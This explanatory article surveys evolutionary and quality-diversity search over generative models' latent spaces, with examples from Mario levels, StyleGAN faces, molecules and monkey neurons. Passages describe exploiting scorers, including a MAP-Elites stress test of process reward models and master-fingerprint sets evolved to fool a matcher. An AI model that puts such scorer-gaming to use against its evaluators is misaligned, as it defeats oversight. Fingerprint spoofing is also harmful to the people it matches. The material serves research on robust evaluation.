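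The third use is to combine several scorers in the fitness function. *Multi-Solvent Graph Neural Network for Reduction Potential Prediction Across the Chemical Space* does this in an evolutionary search for molecules, using five networks, each trained with a different random seed and data split. Averaging reduces errors that differ between networks, but not errors they share. In the invented case with variances of 1 for quality, 1 for shared error and 2 for private error, only 25% of the gain from one scorer is real. Averaging five such scorers cuts the private variance to 0.4 and raises the real share to about 42%, but adding more scorers cannot raise it above 50%.

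The members of an ensemble also can't serve as independent checks on the result, because the search has maximized their average. Ma and colleagues combined the aesthetic score, CLIP and ImageReward, a model of people's general preferences among pictures. They ranked the candidates on each scorer and picked the one with the best average rank. This left no independent scorer, so they added Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal model, to grade the pictures from 0 to 100.

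The table gives their measured transfer figures for random search, which picked the best of about 96 pictures for each of 200 captions. To put the scorers on a common scale, it expresses each gain as a percentage of the gain from searching on that scorer directly. The last column gives the change in Gemini's grade, in points above the unsearched average of 84.29.

| Scorer used in the search | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
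|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 100% | −18% | 3% | +1.75 |
| CLIP | −19% | 100% | 41% | +1.86 |
| ImageReward | 3% | 27% | 100% | +2.80 |
| All three | 46% | 55% | 72% | +3.89 |

The CLIP percentages are rough because the scores have only two decimal places. The search with all three scorers produced the best Gemini grade, although on each scorer it achieved only about half to three-quarters of what a direct search could. It probably helped that the three scorers measure partly different qualities, while five copies of one design may share many errors.

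More scorers don't always help, however, because an unsuitable one can dilute the effect of a suitable one. On a second benchmark, which tests whether objects have the right colors, shapes, numbers and positions, ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the aesthetic score, which doesn't depend on the caption.

An average over many held-out measures can also hide losses on some of them. *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searched for videos with one scorer and evaluated them on six groups of measures that the search never used. For the video generator Wan 1.3B, evolution raised the average from 46.59 to 48.71, but physical plausibility fell by about 7 points while composition rose by 13.49. For a larger generator, HunyuanVideo, evolution raised the average from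 47.58 to 49.48. Choosing the best of several random videos lowered it to 45.86, although the scorer used for the selection would have shown a gain.

### People and laboratories

Human judgment can reveal errors that several automatic scorers share. People rejected the dark Pokémon pictures that EvolGAN's quality network had rated highly, and chemists can similarly rule out molecules that activity classifiers accept. In Langevin and colleagues' ALDH1 test, the control scores agreed with the optimization score, but the optimizer that generates SMILES strings produced molecules very unlike drugs, with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. All three classifiers were trained only to predict activity, so none would penalize a molecule for being unstable or impossible to make.

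Human ratings also need a baseline. He et al. hired annotators, who preferred the evolved videos to those from two other search methods. This doesn't show whether people would prefer the evolved videos to videos generated without search.

For molecules, a physical simulation can serve as an intermediate check. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* describes simulations as generally accurate but computationally intensive. Because a simulation calculates properties from physical principles, it is less likely than a second classifier to repeat errors from the training data.

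The strongest test is to make the molecule and measure its activity. Iktos' *molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) states that molecules with high predicted activity are often inactive when synthesized and tested, mostly because the search has overoptimized the predicted score. Laboratory tests are too slow and costly to run on every candidate, so researchers usually test only a few finalists. Some unevolved molecules from the same generator, tested in the same batch, provide a useful baseline. If they are active as often as the finalists, the search added nothing, even if many of the finalists are active.

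## What does searching for many different solutions add?

A quality-diversity search returns a collection of objects, whereas an ordinary search returns only the best one it finds. The objects differ in features the designer has chosen, such as the number of enemies in a game level, and the search tries to make each one as good as possible. This helps a designer who wants several good options, or an attacker who has several tries. In tests on game levels, quality-diversity search found up to about twice as much variety as random sampling from the same generator. However, it doesn't protect against exploits, and each feature is another measurement that the search can exploit.

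### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search grew out of novelty search, which ignores quality. The survey *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes novelty search as keeping an archive of earlier solutions and scoring each new one by its average distance from them in feature space. This can lead to the best solutions when the route to them passes through poor ones, which an ordinary search would discard. Later algorithms brought quality back by making each solution compete only with similar ones.

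One of the most widely used is MAP-Elites, with which Nguyen and colleagues evolved their fooling images. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as a general method. The designer chooses a few features and divides the range of each into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, and the archive keeps the best solution found so far in each cell, called its elite. With a generator, the algorithm runs like this:

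1. Draw some random latent codes, generate their objects, and measure each object's fitness and features.
2. Put each object in the cell that fits its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the fittest.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate its latent code.
4. Generate and measure the new object. Store it if its cell is empty or if it beats the elite there, and otherwise discard it.
5. Return to the third step until the budget runs out.

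Suppose a generator makes levels for a game like Super Mario Bros., and fitness is the share of a level that a game-playing program completes. The features are the number of enemies (0–8, 9–17 or 18–25) and the number of "sky tiles", objects high above the ground (0–50, 51–100 or 101–150). These ranges give nine cells. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Level | Latent code | Sky tiles | Enemies | Completed | Result |
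|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random | 20 | 3 | 0.60 | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | random | 30 | 5 | 0.90 | replaces level 1 |
| 3 | random | 70 | 4 | 0.50 | fills an empty cell |
| 4 | mutation of 2 | 60 | 12 | 0.40 | fills an empty cell |
| 5 | mutation of 3 | 45 | 6 | 0.80 | loses to level 2 |
| 6 | mutation of 4 | 65 | 2 | 0.70 | replaces level 3 |

The archive ends up with levels 2, 4 and 6. It discards level 5, which scores higher than levels 4 and 6, because level 2 has similar features and a higher score still. Level 4 has the lowest score of the six, but the archive keeps it because no other level has its combination of features. One of its mutations then improves a different cell. Researchers call such solutions stepping stones. Mouret and Clune argue that stepping stones often help MAP-Elites find a better single solution than ordinary searches do, but they call their data preliminary,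 and later work has found other algorithms to be as good or better at that task.

The usual measure of success is the QD-score, which adds up the fitness of all the elites:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{filled cells}} S(G(z_i))$$

The QD-score here is 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.40 = 2.0, with three of nine cells filled. Papers usually also report the share of filled cells, and some divide the QD-score by the total number of cells. The score combines quality with quantity, so an archive of nine poor levels at 0.3 each would score higher, at 2.7.

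Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty either because no latent code leads to it or because the search has not found one that does. In LVE, the generator's training data can cause the first, since a generator trained without any levels with 25 enemies may be unable to make one.

### Directing CMA-ES toward gaps in the archive

MAP-Elites mutates codes in random directions, with steps of a fixed average size. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) introduced CMA-ME, which replaces these mutations with several CMA-ES searches that share one archive. Each search adapts its center, step size and covariance matrix in the usual way, but in the version that later studies adopted, it ranks candidates by how much they improve the archive. Candidates that fill an empty cell rank first, ordered by fitness,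 followed by those that beat an existing elite, ordered by the margin.

Four new candidates for the archive above would rank like this:

| Candidate | Fitness | Current elite in its cell | Rank in CMA-ES | Rank in CMA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | none | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3 | ignored |

CMA-ES would move toward C, the best level so far, while CMA-ME moves mostly toward A, a poor level in an unexplored cell. If no candidate in a generation changes the archive, CMA-ME restarts the search from a randomly chosen elite.

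This ranking can make a search leave a good region too soon. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) gives the example of a cell whose elite scores 0.3. A candidate that scores 99 improves the cell by 98.7, so the search moves toward it. In the next generation, a candidate that scores 100 improves the same cell by only 1, so the search moves away, even though the new candidate is better.

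Their algorithm, CMA-MAE, compares a candidate with a threshold for its cell instead of with the elite. All thresholds start at the same low value. When a candidate with fitness $f$ beats its cell's threshold $t$, the algorithm accepts it and raises the threshold only part of the way:

$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f$$

Suppose five candidates in a row land in a cell that starts empty, and each scores 100. CMA-ME counts improvements of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting threshold of 0, CMA-MAE counts 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search has more time to refine what it has found. After the first candidate, the threshold is only 50, so a candidate that scored 60 would replace the first one in the archive. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore keep a separate record of the best solution in each cell.

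With $\alpha = 0$ the thresholds never rise, and CMA-MAE behaves like CMA-ES. With $\alpha = 1$ and a very low starting threshold, it behaves like CMA-ME. On an artificial test with 100 dimensions, CMA-MAE filled 76% to 83% of the cells for values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.1, compared with 6% at 0 and 44% at 1. The exact value matters little as long as it isn't at either extreme.

CMA-MAE also handles ties in fitness better. When every candidate has the same fitness, thresholds are highest in the cells that the search has visited most, so candidates in the least visited cells show the largest improvements over their thresholds. For example, if no candidate in a fingerprint search matches anyone, they all score zero and CMA-ES has no differences in fitness to guide it. CMA-MAE would still spread out across different kinds of print, provided that the designer had chosen features that distinguish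 them and set the starting threshold below zero.

### Mario levels with more enemies or more jumps

Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018) first applied Bontrager's method to video games, using CMA-ES to evolve Mario levels in the latent space of a GAN. Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020) then applied quality-diversity search to the same kind of generator in *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, and named the task latent space illumination. Their GAN was trained on 15 levels and turned 32 latent numbers into a scene of 16 by 56 tiles. Fitness was how far a game-playing program got across the scene.

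They compared five algorithms on three sets of features. The first set was the number of sky tiles and the number of enemies, with one cell for each pair of values (3,926 cells). The second was whether the program did each of eight things, such as making a high jump, stomping on an enemy or collecting a coin (256 cells). The third was how much a scene's tile patterns differed from those of two human-made scenes (a grid of 3,600 cells). Each algorithm ran 20 times on each set, with 10,000 evaluations per run. "MAP-Elites (line)" is a version whose mutations also move a code along the line between two elites.

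| Algorithm | Sky tiles and enemies: cells filled | QD-score | Eight actions: cells filled | QD-score | Tile patterns: cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 11.1% | 385.1 | 8.9% | 20.2 | 12.5% | 331.5 |
| CMA-ES | 8.0% | 308.6 | 8.3% | 19.8 | 7.5% | 210.6 |
| MAP-Elites | 19.4% | 692.5 | 8.8% | 20.4 | 15.5% | 485.6 |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 18.9% | 682.7 | 8.2% | 18.9 | 15.4% | 488.0 |
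| CMA-ME | 21.5% | 776.8 | 9.4% | 21.6 | 17.4% | 551.3 |

On sky tiles and enemies, CMA-ME filled almost twice as many cells as random search and had a QD-score 12% above that of plain MAP-Elites. CMA-ES did worse than random search, which is unsurprising because it searched only for a scene that the program could finish. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average fitness of about 0.98 for CMA-ES and 0.92 for CMA-ME. CMA-ME therefore had a higher QD-score than CMA-ES entirely because it found more kinds of scene.

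Random search did poorly because it drew codes from the latent prior, so its scenes resembled the training levels, which vary little in these features. Latent space illumination uses the same generator for every set of features. A designer could instead train a GAN that takes the desired features as an extra input, but that requires retraining for each new set, and the output may not have the features requested.

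When eight actions defined the cells, no algorithm clearly beat random search, and none filled 10% of the cells. The program that played the scenes was designed to reach the right-hand edge as fast as possible, so it ran past coins and avoided enemies. The human-made levels filled only 20 of the 256 cells. When a program's behavior defines the features, an empty cell may reflect how the program plays more than what the generator can produce.

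Fontaine and colleagues also tested whether people noticed the differences between scenes. In one study, 91 people watched videos of the program playing ten of the scenes and rated how hard each would be for a human. The numbers of sky tiles and enemies both predicted the ratings, but going from the fewest to the most sky tiles had more than four times the effect of going from the fewest to the most enemies. The researchers think this is because the program mostly ignored enemies. In a second study, 86 people found that scenes with more similar tile patterns also looked more similar.

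### How much would gradients help?

Some scorers provide gradients, and *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses them. Its method is therefore not LVE, but it is the natural comparison because it and LVE can share the same generator, scorer, features and archive. The difference between their results estimates what a search loses without gradients.

The CMA-MEGA algorithm computes the gradient of the fitness and of each feature at the current latent code. It creates each candidate by stepping from that code along a different mixture of these gradients, and CMA-ES adapts the mixture toward steps that improve the archive. With two features, there are three gradients, so CMA-ES adapts three numbers instead of the 512 in the latent code.

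The 2021 test used StyleGAN and CLIP to find faces that match "Elon Musk with short hair." The two features measured how well each face matched "A person with red hair." and "A man with blue eyes." The 2022 study of CMA-MAE ran a similar test with other prompts, then another on StyleGAN2 that searched all 9,216 numbers of the extended latent space $W^+$. The table gives the QD-score divided by the number of cells, with the share of cells filled in brackets. Scores are comparable only within a column because the prompts differ.

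| Algorithm | Gradients | StyleGAN, 2021 | StyleGAN, 2022 | StyleGAN2, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | no | 13.88 (23.15%) | 12.85 (19.42%) | −936.96 (4.48%) |
| MAP-Elites (line) | no | 16.54 (25.73%) | 14.40 (21.11%) | −236.65 (8.81%) |
| CMA-ME | no | 18.96 (26.18%) | 14.00 (19.57%) | not run |
| CMA-MAE | no | not run | 17.67 (25.08%) | not run |
| CMA-MEGA | yes | 21.82 (30.73%) | 16.08 (22.58%) | 9.17 (14.91%) |
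| CMA-MAEGA | yes | not run | 16.20 (23.83%) | 11.51 (18.62%) |

In 2021, the gradient-based CMA-MEGA scored 15% higher than CMA-ME. That result depended on Adam, a standard way of setting the size of gradient steps. Without Adam, CMA-MEGA scored 5.36 and came last. In 2022, CMA-MAE, which doesn't use gradients, scored higher than both CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA, a version of CMA-MEGA that uses CMA-MAE's thresholds.

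Some of CMA-MAE's lead may come from distorted faces, which CLIP can score highly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis report that all the gradient-free searches drifted away from the codes StyleGAN was trained on and produced archives of low-quality images, although CMA-MAE drifted later than the others. Restart rules kept the gradient searches closer to those codes.

The case for gradients is stronger in 9,216 dimensions. Both versions of MAP-Elites drifted to codes so unusual that a penalty made their scores negative, while the gradient methods' scores stayed positive. The researchers left out CMA-ME and CMA-MAE because a covariance matrix of that size has about 42 million distinct entries. Diagonal and limited-memory versions of CMA-ES avoid the full matrix, but the test didn't include a quality-diversity search based on either, so it doesn't show how well the best gradient-free method would do.

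The best way to use gradients also varies with the generator. *Gradient-Informed Quality Diversity for the Illumination of Discrete Spaces* (2023) searches a VAE whose latent code is a list of 1,024 symbols, each with 512 possible values. CMA-MEGA did worse there than a simpler method that mixes the gradients at random.

### Learning from people what counts as different

Enemies are easy to count, but a designer who wants "different styles" of picture may not be able to write down a feature for style. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the features from people's judgments. Each person sees three solutions and says which of two is more like the third. A network then converts every solution into a few numbers, which serve as its features, and training moves the more similar pair closer together:

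$$\max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\bigr)$$

In this formula, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the learned features of the three solutions, not their latent codes, and $D$ is the distance between two sets of features. The person has judged the first solution to be more like the second than the third. The loss is zero when $D(z_1, z_3)$ exceeds $D(z_1, z_2)$ by at least the margin $m$. If $m$ is 1, $D(z_1, z_2)$ is 0.5 and $D(z_1, z_3)$ is 0.7, the loss is 0.8, so training continues to widen the gap between the two distances.

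The first judgments are about random solutions, which are often poor, so features learned from them may not describe the better solutions found later. Ding and colleagues therefore collect new judgments from the archive during the search, retrain the features, and sort the solutions into new cells. They report that the learned features work as well as hand-made ones on robotics and navigation tasks, and that the method made a diffusion model's pictures more varied and more popular in user studies. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a similar method and finds that features learned from people match their wishes much better than features learned from the data alone.

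Research with image generators still mostly uses CLIP to measure the features. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) and *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) test new algorithms on StyleGAN2 faces, using CLIP to score how well each face fits a prompt. The 2025 study also uses CLIP to measure the features by comparing each face with pairs of opposite descriptions, such as a small child and an elderly person.

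A feature can be more than a single number. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) searches for faces of hikers that suit different landscapes. Each cell is a picture of a landscape, and CLIP assigns each generated face to the landscape it rates as closest. The fitness uses CLIP to reward faces that look like a hiker's and fit the landscape, and it penalizes latent codes that are too far from ordinary ones.

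### Ten fingerprints instead of one

Phones usually allow several attempts, so an attacker benefits from a set of prints that match different people. Charity and colleagues evolved such sets in the study that reran the single-print search with a VAE and VeriFinger 12.0. They call their two methods quality-diversity algorithms, but neither uses an archive of cells as MAP-Elites does. Both run CMA-ES ten times in sequence, once per print, and change the fitness function after each run. The researchers leave MAP-Elites-style search to future work.

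Their "diversity" method removes everyone the earlier prints matched, then searches for a print that matches as many of the remaining people as possible. Shmelkin and colleagues had built their sets of nine faces in the same way. The "novelty" method keeps everyone in the data. It records each print as a list of ones and zeros that shows whom it matches, and rewards a new print for how much its list differs from the most similar list already in the set.

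Each of the ten prints had 1,000 generations and the single-print method had 10,000, so the total search effort was about equal. The table gives the share of test subjects matched, averaged over ten trials.

| Method | Prints | FMR 0.01% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prints from the VAE | 10 | 0.14% | 6.75% | 53.77% |
| Single-print method | 1 | 0.95% | 17.92% | 72.72% |
| Diversity | 10 | 2.52% | 33.11% | 93.66% |
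| Novelty | 10 | 2.38% | 40.86% | 96.69% |

At an FMR of 0.1%, the novelty set matched more than twice as many people as the single print, but it had ten tries instead of one. It also matched about six times as many people as ten random prints, which had the same number of tries. A better control would be ten prints from ten separate single-print searches. Those prints might mostly match the same people, or they might do nearly as well as the novelty set. Charity and colleagues claim an advantage over independently evolved prints, but their results table doesn't include a set of them.

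Using ten prints instead of one also raises the match rate expected by chance, from 1.2% to about 11.3%. The novelty set therefore did only about 3.6 times as well as chance, compared with about 15 times for the single evolved print. The sets match more people in total, but each additional print adds far fewer matches than the best print achieves alone.

Novelty and diversity did about equally well in training, at 48.25% and 47.30%, but on new people the novelty sets lost about half as much as the diversity sets. One possible reason is that the diversity method evolves each later print on a smaller group, which makes it easier to fit those particular people. The pattern doesn't hold at the strictest setting, where both methods lost about three-quarters of their matches.

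The novelty score can also reward a useless print. Suppose the first print matches Ann, Ben and Cy, and the distance between two prints is the number of people matched by one but not the other. A print that matches Cy and Dee differs from the first on Ann, Ben and Dee, so its novelty is 3. A print that matches nobody differs on Ann, Ben and Cy, so it gets the same score. Charity and colleagues describe novelty search as requiring a minimum fitness, and such a rule would exclude the print that matches nobody.

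### What an archive does with exploits

Each cell in an archive keeps only the highest-scoring solution found for it. If the best real solution in a cell scores 0.8 and an exploit in the same cell scores 0.95, the archive keeps the exploit and discards the real solution. An archive with 100 cells can therefore return 100 exploits, whereas an ordinary search may return one. An exploit can't directly displace solutions in other cells, so real solutions survive wherever the search finds no exploit. But MAP-Elites mutates its elites, so the offspring of an exploit may land in neighboring cells and replace real solutions there.

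A security tester would use an archive to find many exploits at once. Nguyen and colleagues' single run of MAP-Elites produced fooling images for many classes, which revealed far more about AlexNet's errors than one image could have. Similarly, a set of master prints that match different people can expose several weaknesses in one matcher. Someone who wants good designs doesn't want exploits, and has to check each cell they plan to use, because one good elite is no evidence that its neighbors are good.

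*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) warns against using the number of cells with exploits as a measure of safety. It applies MAP-Elites to models that grade the steps of a worked solution, and sorts attacks by the type and size of the edit. It edits the solutions directly, so this isn't LVE. An empty cell may mean that the cell was searched thoroughly without finding an exploit, or that it was never searched. A filled cell shows only the strongest exploit found, and may contain many others that would still work after developers retrained the model on that one. The archive therefore also has to record which cells have been searched.

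The features can also be wrong. One Mario scene entered the archive as one with many objects to jump to because it had many sky tiles, but the game-playing program finished it without reaching most of them. Counting what the program did instead would fix this, but would bring back the bias of a program that avoids coins and enemies.

CLIP features are easier to exploit, because the search tries to fill cells at both ends of the scale. To fill the cells for faces that don't look like "a small child", it has to lower CLIP's rating for that description. An adult face would do this, but Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that an unrealistic image can too. Their improved setup subtracts the rating for "an elderly person" from the rating for "a small child", so each end of the scale describes a real kind of face. It also penalizes codes far from the training distribution.

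Using one model for both the fitness and the features adds a further risk. In the search for hikers, CLIP is used to judge whether a face looks like a hiker's, assign it to a landscape, and rate how well the two fit. An image that exploits CLIP's errors could be placed in the wrong cell and also score high enough to stay there. A separate model for the features would make this less likely, because an image that exploits the fitness model would not automatically be placed in the wrong cell.

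## What changes when the scorer is a person, a game or a neuron?

A search can exploit a scorer only if the score is a proxy for something else. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evolved images to activate the goldfish unit of an image classifier. Among about 1.4 million photographs, the highest activation was 40.55, from a picture of a goldfish. The evolved image reached 72.42. The extra activation may be an exploit if the goal is a picture of a goldfish, but it is a success if the goal is to study the unit. The same distinction applies when the score comes from a person, a game or a living neuron.

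### People choosing pictures

In Deep Interactive Evolution, a person looks at 20 images and selects the ones with features they want. If they select three, the next 20 images come from those three images' latent codes, 15 crosses that each mix numbers from two of those codes, and two random codes that introduce new features. The program also adds noise to about half of the selected and crossed codes, and the person controls the amount with a slider.

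Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to reproduce a picture of a shoe and a picture of a face, using at least ten generations for each. The volunteers rated their own success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. The low rating for faces is weak evidence that the search itself failed, because the generator may have been unable to produce some of the target faces, which were public-domain pictures or the volunteers' own photographs. The target shoes came from the generator, so a code for an exact copy existed. People are also less particular about small differences between shoes than between faces.

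To check whether the pictures improved, the researchers shuffled all the images each volunteer had selected and asked the volunteer to pick the best. On average, the best face came 79% of the way through the run and the best shoe 56%. Picking at random from ten generations, with equally many images from each, would give an average of 55%. The shoe result fits the volunteers' reports that they found their shoe in the first few generations and then saw little change. The faces kept improving, but most volunteers stopped soon after the required ten generations. The study had no control group choosing from random images, so it doesn't measure how much evolution helped.

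Ten generations of 20 images is 200 evaluations, compared with 26,400 per run in the search for master faces. People tire after a few generations, so the number of evaluations can't grow much. A short latent code makes it easier to search with so few, and so does starting from images that other people have evolved, as on Picbreeder. People can also make better use of each image than a program that returns one number. More than half of the volunteers looked for separate features, such as a hairstyle or the shape of a face, in different images and then tried to combine them.

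With so few evaluations, losing a good image is a serious setback. The program could add noise even to the codes volunteers had selected, so the best image sometimes disappeared. Volunteers asked for a way to save their favorites, and Bontrager and colleagues thought that not having one made people more cautious about exploring.

When someone just wants a picture they like, their choice is the goal, so the search has no gap between score and goal to exploit. But when a crime witness tries to reproduce a suspect's face, their choice is only a proxy for accuracy. Bontrager and colleagues warn that seeing the images could bias the witness's memory, even if the generator could produce every face perfectly. The witness might then sincerely choose the wrong face, and asking them to check it would not reveal the error.

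### Mario levels scored by counting tiles

Volz and colleagues trained their GAN on a single Mario level. They slid a window 28 tiles wide along it, one tile at a time, which gave 173 training images. CMA-ES then searched the generator's 32-dimensional latent space, with at most 1,000 evaluations per run.

In the first test, the search tried to match a target share of ground tiles. It came very close to every target except 20%. The scorer only counted tiles, so it had no errors for the search to exploit. The failure at 20% probably came from the generator, since one level may contain few stretches with so little ground.

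The second test built a level in five sections that became harder. The target for ground was 100% in the first two sections and 70% in the other three, and the last two also had to contain as many enemies as possible. For those two, the search minimized

$$|g - 0.7| + 0.5\,(20 - n)$$

where $g$ is the share of ground and $n$ is the number of enemies. Each extra enemy lowers this value by 0.5, while the error in the ground can never exceed 0.7. Two extra enemies would therefore outweigh any damage to the ground. The search still did well on both, perhaps because the generator could add enemies without removing ground.

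Even an exact count can be a poor measure of difficulty. Volz and colleagues point out that enemies may fall into a hole before Mario reaches them, or that an easier route may avoid the difficult jumps. A level with many enemies and little ground may also be impossible to finish.

### Levels scored by a playing program

To address this, Volz and colleagues had a program play each level. It had won a Mario competition in 2009 and plays better than people do. They used the number of jumps it made, $J$, as an estimate of difficulty. If $p$ is the share of the level it completed, the search for levels with many jumps minimized $F_1$, and the search for levels with few jumps minimized $F_2$:

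$$F_1 = \begin{cases} -p & \text{if } p < 1 \\ -p - J & \text{if } p = 1 \end{cases} \qquad F_2 = \begin{cases} 60 - p & \text{if } p < 1 \\ J - p & \text{if } p = 1 \end{cases}$$

The 60 in $F_2$ keeps the search from preferring levels that the program can't finish over ones that it can. Lower scores are better, and without the 60, a level that stopped the program halfway would score −0.5, while a level that it finished with five jumps would score 4. The program would have reported both results correctly, so the mistake would be in the formula. With the 60 added, the unfinished level scores 59.5.

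$F_1$ has a different problem, which is that a small change to a level can make its score much worse. A level that takes 12 jumps scores −13, but if the last jump becomes impossible, the score rises to −1 or worse. The search still produced some poor levels in late generations. Volz and colleagues think this is because levels with many jumps lie close to unplayable ones in the latent space.

They also acknowledge that they only assumed a link between jumps and difficulty. The number of jumps varies between attempts, and the program can jump repeatedly when it gets stuck under an overhang. They therefore averaged ten attempts per level, or up to 10,000 attempts per run. Averaging reduces random variation, but an overhang that regularly delayed the program would still make a level look hard, even though a person might see the way out immediately.

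The program's abilities therefore shape which levels count as hard. If it finishes a level, the level can be completed, but some jumps may need timing that few people could manage. It may also fail levels that a person would find easy.

Some levels with good scores contained broken pipes. The game treats every pipe tile as a solid block, so a broken pipe doesn't necessarily affect how the program plays. Random samples from the generator also had broken pipes, so the search didn't cause them. *A Novel CNet-assisted Evolutionary Level Repairer and Its Applications to Super Mario* (2020) attributes such errors to the generator, which does not learn the rules for combining tiles.

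### What a search can reveal about a generator

A search can also test what a generator can produce. Edwards, Jiang and Togelius (2021) did this in *Search-Based Exploration and Diagnosis of TOAD-GAN*, which studies a generator that learns to make Mario levels from one example. TOAD-GAN takes 99,960 random numbers per level, and a full covariance matrix for them would have about 5 billion distinct entries. The researchers therefore put a random, untrained network in front of the generator to expand 100 numbers into 99,960, and used CMA-ES to search only the 100.

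The training level had 15 enemies, and the search found levels with as many as 88. It also found levels with enemies on pyramid blocks, where the original had none. But in 10,000 generations, it never found a type of tile that was missing from the training level, because the generator's output has one channel for each type of tile in that level and can't represent any others.

Most failed searches are less conclusive. The search covered at most a 100-dimensional surface in a 99,960-dimensional space, so the generator may be able to make levels that the search could never reach.

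The results also depended on the scale of the codes. The random network's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.6, but TOAD-GAN had trained on noise with a standard deviation of 1. When Edwards and colleagues rescaled the outputs to match, the largest difference from the original level fell from 65% of tiles to 35%, and the highest number of enemies fell from 88 to 65. Codes unlike the training noise gave more variety, but the levels least like the original often lacked recognizable ground with or without rescaling.

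Edwards and colleagues used the same playing program as Volz and colleagues. When they searched for playable levels, the program could finish the best level in each generation. When they searched for unplayable levels, it completed only about 6% to 8% of the best ones on average. They caution that a person or another program might finish some of these. A search for impossible levels can therefore return levels that are impossible only for the program used to score them.

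### Images evolved from live recordings

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used XDream to evolve images, scoring them by the firing of neurons in awake monkeys. Each generation had 40 images, each shown for 100 milliseconds while the monkey looked at a fixed point. The score was the number of spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, minus background activity. The ten best codes went into the next generation unchanged, and crossing and mutation produced the other 30. A session ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

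The 46 experiments on six monkeys tested sites in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex shapes. The response to the evolved images changed significantly in 45 experiments, and the average increase was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Responses to ordinary reference images in the same sessions changed by between −11 and 9 spikes per second on average, so the neurons had not simply become more active overall.

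The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved images drew the stronger response in all but one of them. At one site where natural images did better, the neurons responded slightly more to photographs of a familiar animal-care worker in a mask and gown. The evolved images somewhat resembled that person.

Comparing the strongest responses favors the group that had more chances to produce a high response by luck. A follow-up test on one neuron gives better evidence. Two days after a search, Ponce and colleagues tested the neuron with the best image from each generation and 2,550 natural images, averaging its responses over 10 to 12 presentations of each image. Images from later generations again produced larger responses, which confirmed the improvement.

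### Does the image reflect the neuron or the generator?

A neuron's strong response to an image is real whichever generator made the image. But researchers usually also want to know what the neuron responds to, and some features of the image are there because of the generator, not because the neuron responds to them.

At least in primary visual cortex (V1), the evolved images contain information about the neurons that guided them. Many V1 neurons are known to respond most strongly to edges at particular angles. Ponce and colleagues measured these preferred angles with striped patterns and compared them with the angles in the evolved images. The average correlation was 0.59 over six experiments, versus 0.01 when they shuffled the pairs.

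Xiao and Kreiman tested different generators on units in image classifiers instead of neurons. Several generators that reverse different layers of AlexNet worked about equally well, and so did one trained on pictures of scenes instead of objects. This suggests that their method doesn't depend on one set of training images. It is weaker evidence about what the images mean, because the generators were closely related and different images can produce similar activations. Even with the same generator, searches from different random starting points found images that differed in detail but produced similar activations.

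Wang and Ponce (2026) ran a stronger test in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*. They recorded from one site at a time and used its responses to guide two parallel searches. One used DeePSim, the generator from the earlier monkey experiments, which mostly makes textures and fragments. The other used BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of whole objects. DeePSim is also more flexible. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that DeePSim's training included codes computed from real photographs, and that unfamiliar codes can produce images unlike any object.

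The table shows how many searches raised the firing rate significantly. V4 is an intermediate stage of visual processing, and PIT is the rear part of inferotemporal cortex.

| Area | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The DeePSim results show that the V1 sites had clear preferences and that BigGAN was a poor tool for finding them. A researcher who used only BigGAN might have concluded that the sites had none.

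In PIT, when both searches succeeded, they ended with almost identical responses, averaging 0.821 and 0.820 of each site's maximum, but the pictures often looked very different. At one site, BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and DeePSim produced a brown curved surface similar to the edge of the bird's neck. Someone who saw only the BigGAN picture might have concluded that the site responded to birds. Wang and Ponce think that such neurons mostly respond to local features that can appear in many objects.

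The evidence for shared features is statistically significant but weak for any single pair of images. Measured using a neural network's features, DeePSim and BigGAN images from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for images from different sites. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Much of what a person sees in one evolved image may therefore come from the generator or from the path the search happened to take.

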